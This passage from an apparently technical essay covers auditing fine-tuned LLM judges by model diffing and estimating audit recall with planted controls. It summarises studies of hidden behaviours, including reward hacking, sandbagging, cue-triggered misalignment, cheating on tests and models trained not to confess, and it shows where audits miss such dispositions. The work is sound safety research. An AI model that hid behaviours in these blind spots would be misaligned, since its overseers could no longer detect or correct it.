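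4. Triage the latents. For each one, including shared latents, the auditor multiplies the difference in activity between two matched answers by g·j, where j is the latent's direction in the judge, and ranks the results. Li and colleagues selected latents in a reward model by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected answers, but this also picks out differences that don't affect the score. Latent Scaling can check whether the latents that look new really are, though an old latent should stay on the list. This step gives a shortlist with a predicted effect for each latent. It can also discard a real bias, and planting known biases in other copies is the way to find out how often.

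5. Measure the suspected bias from the outside. For formatting, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then delete only the markup. For citations, the auditor could add irrelevant references, since a relevant one may be a good reason for a higher score. Suppose these references raise the score by 0.6 on average in the audited judge and by 0.1 in the control. The auditor has then established that the judge has the bias and that ordinary grading practice doesn't explain most of it.

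6. Remove the latent and score the same answers again. The auditor should set its activity to zero on both answers. Subtracting a fixed amount of its direction from both won't work at the final layer, because both scores then change equally and the gap stays the same. If the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while removing random directions of similar size leaves it near 0.6, the latent accounts for about two thirds of the bias. The edit should leave the rest of the activation alone. Sun and colleagues replaced whole activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, and reconstruction alone shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, which is more than the bias in this example.

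7. Check what else the removal changes. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) studies judges that favour their own answers, and measures both the share of biased votes that steering corrects and the share of sound votes that it preserves. Three of its four steering vectors flipped 97% of the biased votes, but some also flipped many votes in which the judge had rightly preferred its own answer. If removing "has citations" also makes the judge ignore relevant sources, the latent isn't specific to the bias.

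8. Undo only what fine-tuning changed. If the latent has activity z and directions p in the predecessor and j in the judge, subtracting z(j − p) from the judge's activation restores the predecessor's version of the concept. If this shrinks the gap about as much as removing the latent did, the change in representation is responsible. If it has little effect, the judge has probably attached a value to an old concept in its later layers or output layer, or inherited the bias. The auditor can look for an inherited bias by prompting the predecessor to grade the same pairs.

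9. Repeat the test on other subjects and with other wording, using answers that played no part in choosing the latent. Kassem and colleagues counted a planted behaviour as found only if both steering and the latent's most activating texts supported it, and an auditor should ask for at least as much. If irrelevant references raise scores for medical, legal and programming answers alike, and removing the same latent reduces the effect each time, it is reasonable to call this a disposition of the judge.

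## What finding nothing alarming is worth

An auditor may complete all of these steps and find no latent that biases the score. Whether that result should count as a pass depends on how often the method finds a bad disposition when there is one. The developer will want to count it as a pass, and Anthropic reasoned this way, with caveats, when its team found no deception features among the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

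### An empty diff in numbers

Any ranking of differences has something at the top, so "empty" can't mean that the list is blank. It means that reviewers read the list, tested whatever looked suspicious and confirmed nothing. Two rates determine what this is worth. Recall is the share of judges with a bad disposition for which the audit raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound judges for which it does. If p is the probability, before the audit, that fine-tuning added a bad disposition, Bayes' rule gives

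probability after an empty diff = p(1 − recall) / [p(1 − recall) + (1 − p)(1 − false-alarm rate)]

If 50 of 1,000 judges have a bad disposition (p = 5%) and the false-alarm rate is 20%, 760 of the 950 sound judges get an empty diff. At 90% recall, 5 of the bad judges also get one, so 5 of the 765 judges with an empty diff are bad, or about 0.7%. At 30% recall, 35 bad judges get an empty diff, and the share rises to 35 of 795, or 4.4%.

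| Recall | Probability of a bad disposition after an empty diff |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.6% |

If recall is 20%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the audit does no better than flagging judges at random, and an empty diff doesn't change the probability that the judge has a problem. Below 20%, an empty diff makes a problem more likely. Recall could fall that low if reviewers notice only dramatic labels and a bland bias pushes those labels down the list.

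The false-alarm rate matters much less here. With recall at 30%, halving false alarms to 10% only lowers the probability from 4.4% to 3.9%. The value of an empty diff therefore depends almost entirely on recall. To catch a disposition, the comparison text has to trigger it, the method has to detect it, and a reader has to recognise it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, recall is only 51%. With false alarms at 20%, an empty diff then lowers the probability of the disposition from 5% to 3.1%.

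### Text that never sets the disposition off

A model can behave well on every standard test but badly in a context that resembles some of its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, and it gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck or when the user was bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

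They got a larger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when they used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mix and 25.0% with 90%. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code alone and then tried to repair it with 10,000 harmless conversations. This mostly worked, although misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the Python prompt (0.41%) as without it.

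The cue can also be hard to guess. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model has less reason to generalise from it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that teach GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a prompt has a certain format, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. Some did so at substantial rates when asked to be funny when roleplaying, or when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

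These experiments measured behaviour, so we can only infer what they imply for a diff. A judge's training data could easily be a similar mixture, with mostly fair grades and one bad batch from a supplier that used its own rubric format. The judge might then grade badly only when it sees that format, and a comparison on other text would have little to detect. Activations may give some warning where behaviour doesn't, as the toxic persona latent did in GPT-4o at 5% bad data. But such a warning can't be relied on when both the disposition and its cue are unknown.

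The amount of text sets a ceiling on recall for any disposition that needs a cue. If one transcript in 2,000 contains the cue and the auditor compares the models on 1,000 transcripts, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 61%

Recall therefore can't exceed 39%, however good the method is. A developer can do much better by sampling text from every source of the judge's training data, in its original format, and running a separate diff on each source so that the effect of a small source isn't lost in the average. An outside auditor usually can't do this.

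### What one run of a crosscoder misses

Even if the text triggers the disposition, the crosscoder may not learn a latent for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false alarms to gain higher recall, since missing a critical feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Their design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, has higher recall and more false alarms on synthetic data. They also trained it five times on Llama and Qwen. Three runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in random seed. The other two reserved 3% and 1%.

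| Feature exclusive to one model | Found in the three 5% runs | Found in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 |
| China's loans to developing countries | 2 | 3 |
| Status of Hong Kong | 2 | 2 |
| Status of Taiwan | 2 | 2 |
| South China Sea | 1 | 1 |
| Falun Gong | 1 | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 | 1 |
| Native American history | 1 | 1 |
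| Conservative attacks on opponents | 1 | 1 |

They report American exceptionalism in two of three runs, or four of five counting the smaller dictionaries, whose reserved sections also contained it. It was absent from one of the 5% runs.

The three 5% runs found nine, three and four of the ten features in the table, an average of 53%. This overestimates recall, because the table leaves out any feature that every run missed. The figure also comes from two unrelated models and a handful of political topics, some of which had no clear effect on behaviour. Still, an auditor who trained only the second crosscoder would have seen no sign of American exceptionalism in Llama and could have reported that there was none.

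Training several crosscoders is a good idea, but several empty results from the same method are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the method finds half of all bad dispositions 90% of the time and can never find the other half. Its recall in a single run is 45%. If three runs were independent, the chance that all of them miss a given disposition would be 0.55³, or about 17%. It is actually about 50%, because the second and third runs help only with the half that the method can find. Using different seeds can correct for bad luck in training, but not for anything the runs have in common, such as the comparison text, the layer, the loss and the person reading the labels.

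### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

One thing that runs have in common is that none of them fully rebuilds the activations, and the missing part can affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues measured how much for their crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. They started from the base model's activation, replaced its reconstruction with the chat model's, and left the base model's error in place:

(reconstruction of the chat model) + (error of the base model)

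By the same next-token test that they used on the newest-looking latents, this closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses. They then made the opposite exchange:

(reconstruction of the base model) + (error of the chat model)

This closed slightly more of the gap. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the relevant information must be in both places. But the part that the crosscoder couldn't describe carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part that it could. An auditor who reads every latent and finds nothing worrying has examined only the part that the crosscoder could describe.

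The crosscoder did much better at the start of a response. Over the second to tenth tokens, the latents closed 78% of the gap, and the error closed less than half as much. For a judge that writes its verdict first, the early-token figure may be the better guide. A reward model computes its score at the last token of an answer that can be hundreds of tokens long, so its case is closer to the full-response experiment, although neither experiment involved scores.

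The same exchange would work on a judge. The auditor would combine the predecessor's reconstruction with the judge's error, pass the result through the judge's remaining layers, and see whether a known bias in the scores survives. If answers with citations still get higher scores when every latent is set to the predecessor's version, the latents don't explain that bias. For an unknown bias, the auditor can at least measure how much the judge's scores on ordinary answers depend on the error. If they depend on it heavily, finding no alarming latents is only weak evidence that the judge has no such bias.

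### Audits by people who don't know the answer

Once a disposition is on the list, someone still has to recognise it, and researchers who planted it are poor test subjects for that. Auditing games like the Clarity team's avoid this problem. In one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective. That is encouraging, but three out of four is statistically compatible with a detection rate from 19% to 99%. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result covers only one disposition.

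In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which gave them 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

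The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table gives success rates over 16 runs per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chatting | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
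| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model at all. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in one case. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active. (Two of the tools that only use text succeeded in 15.)

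Sometimes the evidence was there and the agent couldn't use it. One behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. An auditor who sees a latent for "formatted list of sources" in a judge could make the same mistake by asking a few questions about sources and stopping there.

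The agent's success depended as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models as on which tools it used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and then trained more rigorously not to confess. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

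None of the tools compared the model with its predecessor, so these figures don't measure the recall of a diff. They give a rough idea of how well an investigator can turn clues into a specific claim, though ten guesses per run is generous. If a diff had a recall of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, finding nothing would lower a 5% probability of a problem to 2.7%. With a recall of 22.2% and the same false-alarm rate, the probability would fall only to 4.9%.

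The 20% is an assumption here too. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would wrongly flag a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included harmless decoys. The auditors missed some sandbagging models and wrongly flagged some harmless ones.

### Do planted dispositions resemble real ones?

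All of these success rates come from planted behaviours, some of which are probably too easy to find because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found these traces even on unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their own models. A judge that learned to prefer confident wording from 100,000 varied comparisons would probably have no such trace.

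Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 small Gemma models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one about which cars to buy. Supervised training on the rule had reduced the models' chat quality to 85.7% of the original model's, and another model could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did less damage. The logit lens tended to become more helpful for working out the rule where general ability recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour was 0.76.

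A tool's poor result on a damaged model organism may underestimate how well it would work on a healthy judge, while a good result on a narrowly trained model organism may overestimate it. Because the error can go in either direction, marking down every published success rate would not correct for it.

Another approach is to use behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, when given a short program, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

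They used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. An agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviours, but here none of them improved on reading the transcript alone, for either model tested. The tools usually picked up both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. In the output of one tool, which describes activations in words, the connection appeared explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

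This is worrying for anyone who wants to extrapolate from planted behaviours, though the test measured a different skill from finding a disposition. The agent already knew which behaviour was in question, and the transcript often contained enough clues for a good guess. None of the tools compared two models. A diff could still draw attention to a behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Measuring recall with planted controls

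A developer can estimate the recall of diffing for a particular judge by planting known dispositions in extra copies of it, each trained from the same predecessor on the same grading data. One copy might reward irrelevant citations, another might penalise informal wording, and a third might favour a particular company. The auditors run their usual diff on each copy without knowing which disposition it contains. The share of planted dispositions they identify estimates recall for the whole audit, from choosing the text to reading the labels. The copies serve as positive controls, like the samples with a known amount of contaminant that chemists use to check a test.

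Suppose the developer plants 20 different dispositions and the auditors find all of them. This doesn't prove that recall is 100%. If the true miss rate is m, and each planted disposition is a separate trial, the chance of finding all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 14%. With a miss rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, an empty diff on the real judge would lower a 5% probability to about 0.9%. That is a substantial reduction for what is mostly a matter of running the same pipeline 20 more times. If the auditors miss one of the 20, the bound rises to about 22%. To bring it down to 5%, they would need to find 59 out of 59.

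The nearest published equivalent is probably the Delta-Crosscoder test, which found the flaw in all ten models and would bound the miss rate at 26%. But that test wasn't blind, and six of the ten models had the same kind of flaw, emergent misalignment. A method that can detect emergent misalignment in one Llama model can probably detect it in the next, so the ten results provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. Planting a single bias 20 times with different seeds would likewise provide less evidence than 20 independent tests.

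A bigger problem is that the 14% miss rate applies only to dispositions like the planted ones. Suppose half of the bad dispositions that fine-tuning might add resemble the planted ones, and the method misses 14% of these. Suppose the other half are of kinds nobody thought to plant, and the method misses all of them. The overall miss rate is then 57%, and an empty diff lowers the probability of a bad disposition only from 5% to 3.6%. More controls of the same kind would hardly help, since even if the method missed none of the first half, the overall miss rate would be 50%. This is a serious limitation because people use diffs largely to find things nobody thought of.

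A developer can reduce the problem by planting a wide variety of dispositions, including some with rare triggers. Some should come from a few bad grades scattered through the real training data, as an accidental bias might, because a separate round of narrow training leaves obvious traces. The AuditBench results show why the planting method should vary too. The best tool succeeded on 86.6% of runs with one type of model trained on documents, and an auditor who had used only such models as controls would have greatly overestimated how well the tool works on the others.

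The dispositions should also vary in strength. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe a convenient way to do this, which they use to make model organisms more realistic. They average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

The planted behaviour is at full strength at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. For a judge, the "original" would be a copy trained on the same grading data with nothing planted. The developer could lower q until the auditors stop finding the planted behaviour, then measure how much it still biases the scores. If the diff detects a preference for citations only when that preference adds at least 0.3 points to a score, an empty diff is evidence against a preference that large but not against one that adds 0.1 points. Whether a 0.1-point bias matters depends on how the developer will use the scores.

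The audit also needs negative controls, which are copies of the model with nothing planted in them. They provide the false-alarm rate and stop reviewers from assuming that every model has something wrong with it. Ideally, the real judge would be mixed in, unlabelled, with the planted and clean copies, so that reviewers apply the same effort and the same standard of description to all of them. The developer should also decide in advance what counts as finding a disposition, because "something about sources" could pass for a success once everyone knows that the answer was citations. Controls can't help with biases that the judge inherited from its predecessor, because the diff cancels these out however good its recall is.

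Finally, controls can show which methods are worth combining. In AuditBench, the agent that only chatted found a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs and an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60. With transcripts from the automated auditing program, it found the first in 41 runs and the second in 37. Each approach succeeded in about 60% of runs across the two behaviours, while an auditor who used both could expect to succeed in at least 79%. A crosscoder and a set of edited answers might complement each other in the same way on a judge. The developer could measure how often both methods fail by counting the planted dispositions that both missed, without assuming that their failures are independent.
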